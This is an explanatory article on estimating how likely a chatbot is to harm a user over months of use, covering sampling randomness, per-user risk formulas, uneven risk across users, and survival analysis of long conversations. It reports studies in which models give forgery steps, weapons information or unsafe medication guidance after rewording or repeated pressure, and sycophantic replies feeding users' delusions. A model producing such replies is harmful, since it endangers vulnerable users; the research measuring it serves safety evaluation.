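# Measuring the risk that a chatbot harms a user over months of conversation

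## Why can a chatbot pass its safety tests and still harm some of its users?

Developers usually test a chatbot's safety by sending it a fixed set of prompts, labeling each reply as acceptable or harmful, and reporting the pass rate, which is the share of prompts that get an acceptable reply. Per-user risk is the probability that a person who uses the chatbot over a stated period receives at least one harmful reply. The pass rate can be very near 100% while the per-user risk over several months is still large enough to affect thousands of people.

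A chatbot can pass its safety tests and still harm some users because its replies vary and people send it many messages. It runs on a large language model, a program that builds each reply from pieces of text picked partly at random, so one acceptable reply to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the next one will be acceptable. A safety test may contain a thousand prompts, and someone who sends 30 messages a day sends more than that in five weeks.

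Testers define harmful replies differently. A harmful reply may offer practical help with a crime, or encouragement to someone in a mental health crisis. Most research on measuring rare harmful replies dates from 2024 or later and borrows heavily from older fields that study rare failures, such as reliability engineering and statistical physics.

### How a model draws a reply

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how it generates a reply. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws one token at random according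 to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws the token that marks the end of the reply.

In a worked example with a four-word vocabulary, the possible next words after "So long and thanks for" are "all", "the", "your" and "that". Their logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. "All" is the most likely next word, but the model picks it less than half the time, and picks "that" about one time in twelve.

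Temperature is a number by which the program divides the logits before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" reaches 0.95. As the temperature approaches 0, the program takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most chatbots sample instead.

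A chatbot can refuse a prompt on one occasion and give a harmful reply to the same prompt on another because it samples each token at random, with probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Suppose that a prompt leads to a reply that opens like a refusal 999 times in 1,000. The other time, the reply opens like an answer, so the tokens that follow are likely to continue the answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) prints two replies that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave to the same request for help with forged identity papers. One declines in two sentences, while the other offers general information, warns that forgery is illegal, and then gives steps for educational purposes.

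Safety training makes harmful replies unlikely but not impossible. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe it as pushing undesirable replies into the tails of the distribution, and they expect that events nobody saw during development will occur once millions of people use a model. Their experiments measured the readability and probability of children's stories from a very small model, so their case for harmful replies rests on the scale of use rather than on measurement.

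Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server handles many people's requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran the same prompts five times at temperature 0 and got identical text all five times for 73.4% of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 17.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

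Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and had another language model label every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. When only the seed varied, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

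Not all of these flips indicate danger. Some come from inconsistent labelling. For Qwen2.5-7B, 9 of the 154 prompts with five identical replies still received mixed labels. Many others come from requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Larsen classed 89% of the 112 copyright requests as unstable and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The self-harm result is only mildly reassuring, because 20 sampled replies would usually miss one that occurs once in a thousand. Larsen also found that on Llama-3.1-8B a single reply agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. But the majority is the wrong measure for a rare harm, because a prompt with 19 refusals and one dangerous answer counts as refused.

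### Turns, rates and risks

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A user history is all the turns one person has with a chatbot over a stated period, across all sessions. A harmful reply is one that a person or a judge decides meets a stated definition of harm. A judge is an automated classifier or language model that labels replies. None of these measures captures whether a harmful reply goes on to injure anyone.

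The definition of harm can substantially change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) drew 100 replies to each of 90 safety prompts from several models at temperature 0. When only replies labelled harmful counted as failures, Google's Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B (5.4% of replies against 1.3%). When replies that merely failed to refuse also counted, the ratio rose to eleven to one. It fell to two and a half to one when gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced fairly often, was counted as well.

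The pass rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an acceptable reply, usually judged from one or a few samples each. Query risk is the probability that the model produces a harmful reply to one fixed input, where the input includes any earlier conversation still in view. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, call the same quantity elicitation probability. The per-turn rate is the probability that a turn drawn from a stated population of turns contains a harmful reply. It is an average of query risks: if D(c) is the share of turns with input c, and Q(c) is the query risk of that input, then

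p = the sum, over all inputs c, of D(c) × Q(c).

Per-user risk, finally, is the probability that a user receives at least one harmful reply within the stated period.

Under the formula for p, a harmful reply can be rare either because the input is unusual (D(c) is tiny but Q(c) is large) or because the input is ordinary but rarely draws a harmful reply (Q(c) is tiny). Suppose two chatbots both have a per-turn rate of 1 in 100,000. The first always gives a harmful reply to a strange kind of message that makes up 1 turn in 100,000, and never otherwise. The second has a query risk of 1 in 100,000 on every message. Resampling everyday prompts would never expose the first chatbot's fault, because testers have to find the kind of message that triggers it, whereas enough samples from any message would expose the second's.

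Researchers have tended to study one kind of rarity at a time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model deterministic, so the probability comes entirely from the random choice of input. Angell and colleagues fix the input and study the distribution of outputs.

Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a chatbot gives a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, as different people might phrase them, without trying to trick the chatbot. They then estimated each version's query risk, the chance that it produces a harmful response, using importance sampling. This method samples from a model altered to make harm common, then corrects for the alteration. Rewording alone often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.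 For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The worst of 25 overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but the query risk measured for one wording is still a poor guide to the risk for similar wordings.

### Ten thousand replies to the same request

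An earlier part of the same study gives the clearest measurement of how much a single sample can miss. Angell and colleagues took 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used them without a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's safety training. From each of five open models, they collected one greedy reply per request, and then 10,000 replies per request sampled at temperature 1. A judge scored each reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

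| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to about five of the 313 requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to about 232 of them. Olmo-3-7B went from one request to 56. The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples, but to more of them beyond 1,000 samples per request.

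The share of requests with at least one harmful reply can only grow with more draws, so part of the rise comes from how the share is counted. But the size of the rise indicates how high the query risks were. A request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 74% of requests, so most of them must have had a query risk somewhere around 1 in 10,000 or above, even though nearly all of them passed on the greedy reply.

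Mistakes by the automated judge are a more serious worry. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them, and at 10,000 replies per request even a few matter. If the judge mislabeled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the requests would show at least one "harmful" reply even if the model never gave one. The Olmo figure suggests a limit on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms fell evenly across requests, a rate above roughly 1 in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo past its 17.9% with no real failures. False alarms at that rate could therefore explain at most a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, though a judge may err more often on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

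The comparison also changes both the number of replies and the temperature. Broadwater isolated the effect of the number of replies by keeping the temperature at 0 and comparing 3 replies per prompt with 100. The share of prompts with no failure was lower with 100 replies for all four of his models, including OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o.

How far these results apply to everyday chatbot use is less certain. The five models in the table are small, they do not reason at length before answering, and each received a single message that openly asked for something harmful. Most people never send such messages, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable. The experiment shows that a query often carries a low but real risk even when the model's greedy response is harmless, but it does not measure the per-turn rate of harm in ordinary conversation.

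### From one turn to six months

To get from a per-turn rate to a per-user risk, suppose that the rate p is the same on every turn, and that the turns are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances on another. A turn then goes by without a harmful reply with probability 1 − p. Two turns both do so with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n turns with probability (1 − p)^n. The user receives at least one harmful reply in every other case, which gives

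per-user risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When n × p is well below 1, the probability of at least one harmful reply is close to n × p. The approximation becomes inaccurate as n × p nears 1. Angell and colleagues apply it to a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and get 1. That is the expected number of harmful replies per day, whereas the probability of at least one is 63%.

A person who exchanges 30 turns a day with a chatbot for 180 days has 5,400 turns in total. If each turn has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the person's chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.99999^5,400, or 5.3%. At 1 in a million, the chance falls to 0.54%, but among a million people with the same habits, about 5,400 would still receive at least one harmful reply within six months.

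If the developer tests the same chatbot on 1,000 prompts, with one reply to each, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%. This assumes for now that the prompts resemble ordinary turns, so that each reply has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The developer would almost certainly record a perfect score, even though the chatbot gives a harmful reply to one in nineteen heavy users.

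| Per-turn rate | Per-user risk over 5,400 turns | Chance that 1,000 test turns show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.54% | 99.9% |

A test of 1,000 turns with no failures is therefore compatible with a per-user risk of 42%, half a percent or almost zero. Wu and Hilton make the same point about much smaller probabilities. When the true probability is far below one over the number of samples, the observed average is nearly always 0 and cannot be used to distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. According to Jones and colleagues, typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day.

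Real turns do not all carry the same risk, and the formula extends easily to cover that. If the i-th turn has query risk p_i, the chance of at least one harmful reply over n turns is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. In their experiments with Anthropic's models, it could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful output. A developer who searches only for prompts that reliably break the model can therefore find none even when the aggregate risk is high.

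### What a pass rate is still good for

Pass rates are still useful for spotting a bad model, or a new version that has suddenly become worse. A test with one reply per prompt can cover hundreds of topics with the resources needed to examine a few in depth. Broadwater, who argues for depth, grants that such tests suit coverage. They also catch failures that happen often. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the single greedy reply was enough to identify Llama-3.2-1B as much the worst of the five models and Olmo-3-7B as the best. The order of the models was the same after 10,000 samples, except for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied on the single reply.

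The formula uses the risk per turn of real conversation, which a safety test does not measure directly. Safety tests consist mostly of provocative prompts that ordinary users seldom send, so a failure rate of 1.6% on such a test may overstate the risk per turn. The test can also understate it, because a chatbot may refuse prompts written to be recognisably dangerous more firmly than a worried message that only hints at its subject. Someone has to establish how risk on test prompts relates to risk on real turns before the test result can be used in the formula.

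Even with a sound estimate of p, the 5.3% in the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that every user has the same per-turn rate. If a small group receives most of the harmful replies, most users face a risk well below 5.3% and the small group faces a much higher one. The second assumption is that the rate stays constant from the first turn to the 5,400th. Most safety tests send a single opening message, so if a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer, the measured rate will understate the risk to the heaviest users.

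## Is the risk spread evenly across users?

The six-month example treated all users alike. In practice, some people send a few messages a week and others send dozens a day. A chatbot also has fewer chances to harm someone who wants help with a spreadsheet than someone who wants to stop taking a medicine. If the risk varies between users but its average stays the same, fewer people receive a harmful reply, and those who do tend to receive more of them.

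Suppose two users can each expect one harmful reply over six months. Each has a 63% chance of receiving at least one, so on average 1.26 of them are affected. If one user can instead expect two harmful replies and the other none, the first has an 86% chance of receiving at least one, and the average number of people affected falls to 0.86. The expected number of harmful replies is two in both cases, but fewer people are affected in the second because extra risk for someone already likely to receive a harmful reply mostly adds repeats.

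### A formula for unequal users

Let λ be the number of harmful replies that a particular user can expect over the period, which is their number of turns multiplied by their own per-turn rate. If harmful replies are rare and independent, the user receives none with probability e^(−λ), which is almost exactly the (1 − p)^n of the earlier formula. A common way to describe how λ varies between people is the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters. One is the mean, m. The other, k, measures evenness, and a low k means that a few people have very high values. Averaging e^(−λ) over a gamma distribution gives (1 + m/k)^(−k), so

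share of users affected = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k).

Epidemiologists use this gamma-Poisson model for the number of people each patient infects (*Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data*), and parasitologists use it for the number of parasites in each host. McVinish and Lester (2024) prove in *A graphical exploration of the relationship between parasite aggregation indices* that lowering k at a fixed mean always makes the distribution more unequal. As k grows, users' risks become more alike and the share affected approaches 1 − e^(−m).

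In the six-month example, 5,400 turns at a rate of 1 in 100,000 make m = 0.054.

| Evenness, k | Users with at least one harmful reply | Harmful replies per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| All users alike | 5.3% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 13.5 |

Among a million such users, the chatbot gives about 54,000 harmful replies in every row. These replies affect about 52,600 users if all users are alike, and about 18,400 if k is 0.01. When k is small, it roughly equals the fraction of individuals responsible for 80% of events, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a study of superspreading. So a k of 0.01 means that about 1% of users account for 80% of the harmful replies. The share of users affected can mislead on its own, because it can fall by two thirds while the number of harmful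 replies stays the same.

The value 0.01 is only an illustration, and the gamma shape is an assumption. McVinish and Lester found that this shape generally fitted data on 269 pairs of parasite and host, but they warn that a very different distribution would change the results. If exactly 1% of users carried all the risk equally, each would receive an average of 5.4 harmful replies, nearly all would receive at least one, and the share of all users affected would be 1.0% instead of 1.8%.

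### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two rare figures that help show whether the risk is concentrated in a few users. The company estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same few people send most of these messages, the share of users should be lower than it would be if the messages were scattered randomly across all users.

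ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* reports about 18 billion messages a week, of which 0.01% is 1.8 million. If those 1.8 million messages were spread at random over 800 million people, the average would be 0.00225 per person, and 1 − e^(−0.00225), or 0.22%, of users would have at least one. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is about a third of that, or 560,000 people with an average of 3.2 such messages each.

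The clustering is stronger for emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI found these signs in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. If those 5.4 million messages were scattered at random, they would come from 0.67% of users, more than four times the actual share. OpenAI's figures on suicide aren't suited to this calculation because it counted users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

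All of these figures measure signs of distress in users, not failures by the model. Someone may describe a delusion and receive an excellent reply. The figures show which users a bad reply could seriously harm. OpenAI gave error rates only for deliberately difficult test conversations, which it says do not represent average traffic.

The inputs are also rough. A figure of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, which would put the scattered share between 0.11% and 0.34%, still above 0.07%. The message count is older than the user count. It dates from July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), as quoted in National Review. Using that user count raises the scattered share slightly, to 0.26%.

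An even scatter is not a realistic benchmark because message counts vary widely between users, but the variation hardly matters for messages this rare. Even if all 18 billion messages came from people who each sent 1,000 a week, random scatter would still reach 0.21% of users. The clustering must therefore come mainly from what people write about or the state they are in.

A user may show these signs only briefly, however, since three messages in a week could all come from one bad evening. If the same 560,000 people showed these signs every week, the share of users affected over 26 weeks would stay at 0.07%, but if different people showed them each week, it would reach about 1.8%. Weekly totals would be the same in both cases, but a six-month measure of per-user risk depends on which is closer to the truth.

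### Use, topic and vulnerability

A typical user sends far fewer than 30 messages a day. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found a median of 1.18 user turns a day in a research panel of established ChatGPT users. At that pace, a person has about 210 turns in 180 days. At a per-turn rate of 1 in 100,000, their risk over that period is 0.21%, compared with 5.3% for a user who sends 30 messages a day.

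*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Most people used it on few days, but a minority used it on many. People who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each, so users differed even more in total use than in days of use. Individual habits changed very little over the period, so the gap between heavy and light users is unlikely to close within a few months.

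How concentrated use is depends on the product. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that, in a hospital tool for searching patient records, the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day did 59% of all tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 2% of users produced more than 80% of the conversations in the fiction-writing part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The WildChat figure calls for caution because the study had to estimate users from internet addresses and, as Hicke and Tomlinson found, WildChat contains an unusually large share of heavy users.

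Risk depends on what users talk about as well as how much they talk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, or if the person hands moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. These rates are per conversation, but they lead to differences between people when one person mostly writes code and another mostly asks about a failing marriage.

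In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues measured individuals by running 25 classifiers for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most classifiers, most users triggered them rarely or almost never, while a small number in the top tenth did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional content was therefore spread very unevenly even among these heavy users, although it is not the same as harm.

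Heavy use and risky topics don't always go together. The heavy voice users showed more emotional signs than a random sample of voice users, but Hicke and Tomlinson's most active Copilot users leaned towards professional tasks. The number of turns someone takes is therefore a poor guide to their λ unless we also know something about what the turns cover.

Fewer studies count risky replies per person. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a language model rate the replies in 15,555 health conversations. Between 21% and 26% of the conversations in each country contained a high-risk reply. If everyone who asked about health had held the average number of health conversations, each with the average chance of a high-risk reply, about 99% of them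 would have received at least one. The actual share ranged from 52% in Nigeria to 62% in Pakistan.

Differences in use explain much of that gap. The median Indian user had 4 health conversations, while the mean was almost 20. At India's rate of 21.5% per conversation, four conversations give a 62% chance of at least one high-risk reply, close to the observed 58%. In Brazil, the median of 7 conversations gives 83%, well above the observed 59%, so high-risk replies probably also clustered by topic or person. Conversations about managing a specific condition were high-risk 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for those seeking general health information. The ratings come from a model rather than clinicians, and nobody recorded what happened to the users afterwards.

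The same reply can be riskier for a more vulnerable user. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested this by re-rating 5,657 of the conversations after giving the judge a profile drawn from the user's earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. Measured risk rose most for fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe. Some of the change comes from the scoring instructions, which let the judge take off a point for a highly vulnerable user. But at least one conversation in eight lost three or more points on the seven-point scale.

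Vulnerable users do not always have more risky exchanges. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that in role-play companion apps, such exchanges were not concentrated in vulnerable groups, and suggested that healthy users were probably testing the chatbot's limits. But in the Claude data, disempowerment potential rose with signs of vulnerability. How often someone gets a risky reply also differs from how badly it affects them, and a count of harmful replies captures the effect only if the judge knows something about the user.

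The worst-affected users experience harm repeatedly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs hold 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Because the researchers selected people who had already been harmed, the logs can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Each of these people may have received thousands of harmful replies, but a measure of whether a user received at least one would count them the same as someone who received only one.

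### Looking at the worst-off users

Per-user risk counts a person with one harmful reply the same as a person with a thousand, and the average rate doesn't show how unevenly harmful replies are distributed across users. A high percentile of λ, such as the 99th (the value that 99% of users fall below), makes this inequality visible. Another option is to average λ over the 1% of users above that value.

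With m = 0.054 and k = 0.01, the user at the 99th percentile can expect about 1.4 harmful replies in six months and has roughly a three in four chance of receiving at least one. The worst-off 1% can expect an average of 4.2 each, 77 times the overall mean. If all users were alike, both expected counts would be 0.054.

The percentile has to be high enough to reach the users most at risk. In the same example, the 95th percentile is only 0.018, a third of the mean, because nearly all the risk falls on the top few percent of users. A percentile also ignores how large the risk is above the cut-off. If the risk doubled for the worst-off 0.1% of users, the 99th percentile would not change, but the mean over the worst-off 1% would rise.

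Both measures are easy to get wrong, because developers can observe only how many harmful replies a user received, not how many that user could expect. If all users were alike, with m = 0.054, about 5% would still receive at least one harmful reply by chance. An analyst who ranked users by their counts would find that the worst 1% received an average of 1.1 each, 21 times the average for all users, even though their risk was no higher. To avoid this mistake, developers can pick out the worst-off users in one period and measure their rate in the next. If their high counts were only bad luck, the rate will fall back to the average. Developers can also group people by something known in advance, such as their usual topics or how much they use the chatbot, and compare the groups.

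## Does the risk rise as a conversation goes on?

In tests where a user keeps pressing for something harmful, a chatbot's replies usually become less safe as the conversation goes on, although OpenAI reports that this happens less with its newer models. The six-month example used the same risk for every turn, so it needs a formula that allows the risk to change.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard at a given turn is the probability that the chatbot gives a harmful reply at that turn, given that it has not done so before. The survival curve shows the share of conversations with no harmful reply up to each turn. Both ideas come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same definition of hazard for a different failure, the first time a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

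Conversations end at different lengths, and if someone stops after two harmless turns, nobody knows whether the third would have been harmful. Statisticians call such a conversation censored. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each censored conversation up to the turn where it ends. The hazard at each turn is the number of first harmful replies divided by the number of conversations that reached that turn without an earlier one. The survival figure, the estimated probability of no harmful reply so far, is the previous turn's figure multiplied by one minus the hazard.

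Here is the calculation for 100 invented conversations.

| Turn | Conversations with no earlier harmful reply | First harmful replies | Users who stop after a harmless reply | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 2 | 28 | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | 23 | 4.0% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | 24 | 4.0% | 88.1% |

The risk over four turns is 11.9%. Dividing the 7 harmful conversations by all 100 gives 7%, which is too low because most people left before the fourth turn. Excluding the harmless conversations that ended early gives 7 out of 31, or 23%, which is too high.

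Censoring also occurs when testers reach their sampling limit before seeing an unsafe reply. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers how many replies to one prompt a tester must sample to get an unsafe one. If the chance of an unsafe reply is one in a million and the tester can sample only ten replies per prompt, nearly every prompt is censored.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the people who leave would have faced the same risk as the people who stay. If people in a crisis have the longest conversations, later turns come from a higher-risk group, and the hazard rises even if no conversation becomes more dangerous with length. Differences between users can also make the hazard fall. Suppose again that 1% of users carry all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 per turn. Over 1,000 turns, about 63% of those users receive a harmful reply and drop out of the calculation.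 The hazard among the remaining users falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 270,000, although nobody's own risk has changed.

A discrete-time hazard model can separate some of these effects. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, use one of the form

log(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = a_t + b × x,

where h_t is the hazard at turn t, a_t is a baseline for that turn, and x describes the conversation (1 if it concerns health, say, and 0 otherwise). To fit it, the analyst makes one row of data for every turn at which a first harmful reply could have occurred. The table above gives 100 + 80 + 50 + 25 = 255 rows, of which 7 contain one. A logistic regression on these rows then estimates a_t and b. Without x, the fitted hazards are exactly those in the table. If health topics doubled the odds of harm (b = 0.69), a baseline hazard of 4.0% would become 7.7%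 in a conversation about health.

Bogdanov and colleagues fitted their model to 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a language model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The language model took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and had taken it by the last step in 17.6%, so the hazard over the other 19 steps averaged about 0.7% per step. The result shows that a hazard can fall as a run goes on, although taking the small reward harms no one.

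Once the hazards are known, they take the place of the query risks in the earlier formula for turns with different risks:

per-user risk = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n),

with turns counted across all of a user's sessions. The turns need not be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on what came before. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove that if the hazard never drops below some value ε, the risk over n turns is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. A hazard that falls fast enough avoids this. If it starts at 1% and halves at every turn, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

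How people divide their turns into conversations can matter as much as how many turns they take. Suppose the hazard per turn is 1 in 100,000 for the first ten turns of a conversation and 1 in 10,000 after that, and that it resets when the user opens a new one. Over 5,400 turns, the risk is 5.3% for someone whose conversations last ten turns and 39% for someone whose conversations last a hundred. A test that used only opening messages would give the same result for both users.

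### Fifty-one replies under pressure

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) followed conversations for much longer than most safety tests. It tested three open models on two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

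In the short conversations, the chatbot wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides continued this way until the chatbot's sixth reply. This produced a tree of 2,048 paths, and the researchers built ten trees for each model and request. The number of paths doubles with every message, so they could not follow every branch of a long conversation. Instead, they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request and continued each one to the chatbot's 51st reply.

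| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In all six cases, most of the decline came within the first six replies. The starting figures are rough because each tree has only two first replies. A score of 100% over ten trees therefore means 20 safe replies out of 20.

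These percentages set a minimum for the risk over a whole conversation. Since 85% of Gemma's 51st replies to the medical request were unsafe, at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply. The percentages are not hazards, because the conversations continued after an unsafe reply.

The chatbot's replies kept getting worse even though Llama Guard rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe. After the first 15 to 20 exchanges, that share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. The decline therefore does not seem to be explained by the user's messages becoming more openly harmful. Salmani and Lewis think the accumulated history affects the replies as well as the latest message. They also warn that the simulated user can still be pursuing the original aim in a message that a classifier rates as safe.

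The experiment used one judge, which may have rated replies more harshly because of the hostile conversation around them. It covered only two requests, and Salmani and Lewis do not estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests. They also cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of repetition and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Few people ask for help with a weapon 50 times, so the figures come from a severe test of fairly small models, not a typical long conversation. However, *SafeMT* (2025) also found more harmful replies in longer dialogues, of up to eight turns, with models that accept images.

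### Three turns about medicine

A user does not have to be so persistent. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations with help from language models and two physicians. In each, the user describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it without a doctor, and asks for guidance on medicines. The user then asks for the same help twice more in different words, for instance as a hypothetical question. All eight models received the same follow-ups, regardless of their replies. A reply counted as unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan by recommending a drug, giving a dose or explaining how to obtain the drug, even if it also advised seeing a doctor.

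Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. Of the conversations whose first reply was safe, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This rate, called collapse, was the main measure, and it ranged from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The published counts are enough to calculate the hazard at turns 2 and 3, meaning the share of previously safe conversations that had an unsafe reply at that turn. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,565 had their first unsafe reply at turn 2, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had theirs at turn 3, a hazard of 16.6%. More than half of all third replies were unsafe, but nearly nine in ten of those came in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply. If the turns were independent, the three unsafe rates would imply that 87% of conversations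 contained an unsafe reply, but the actual share was 71.6%.

The jump at turn 2 may be due more to the new wording than to the length of the conversation. Among conversations that started safely, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe when the follow-up appealed to what other people do, compared with 21.5% when it asked about pharmacies or obtaining the medicine. The hazard was lower at turn 3 partly because of which models' conversations remained. Of the 1,350 remaining conversations, at least 316 were with Grok and at most 44 were with Gemini.

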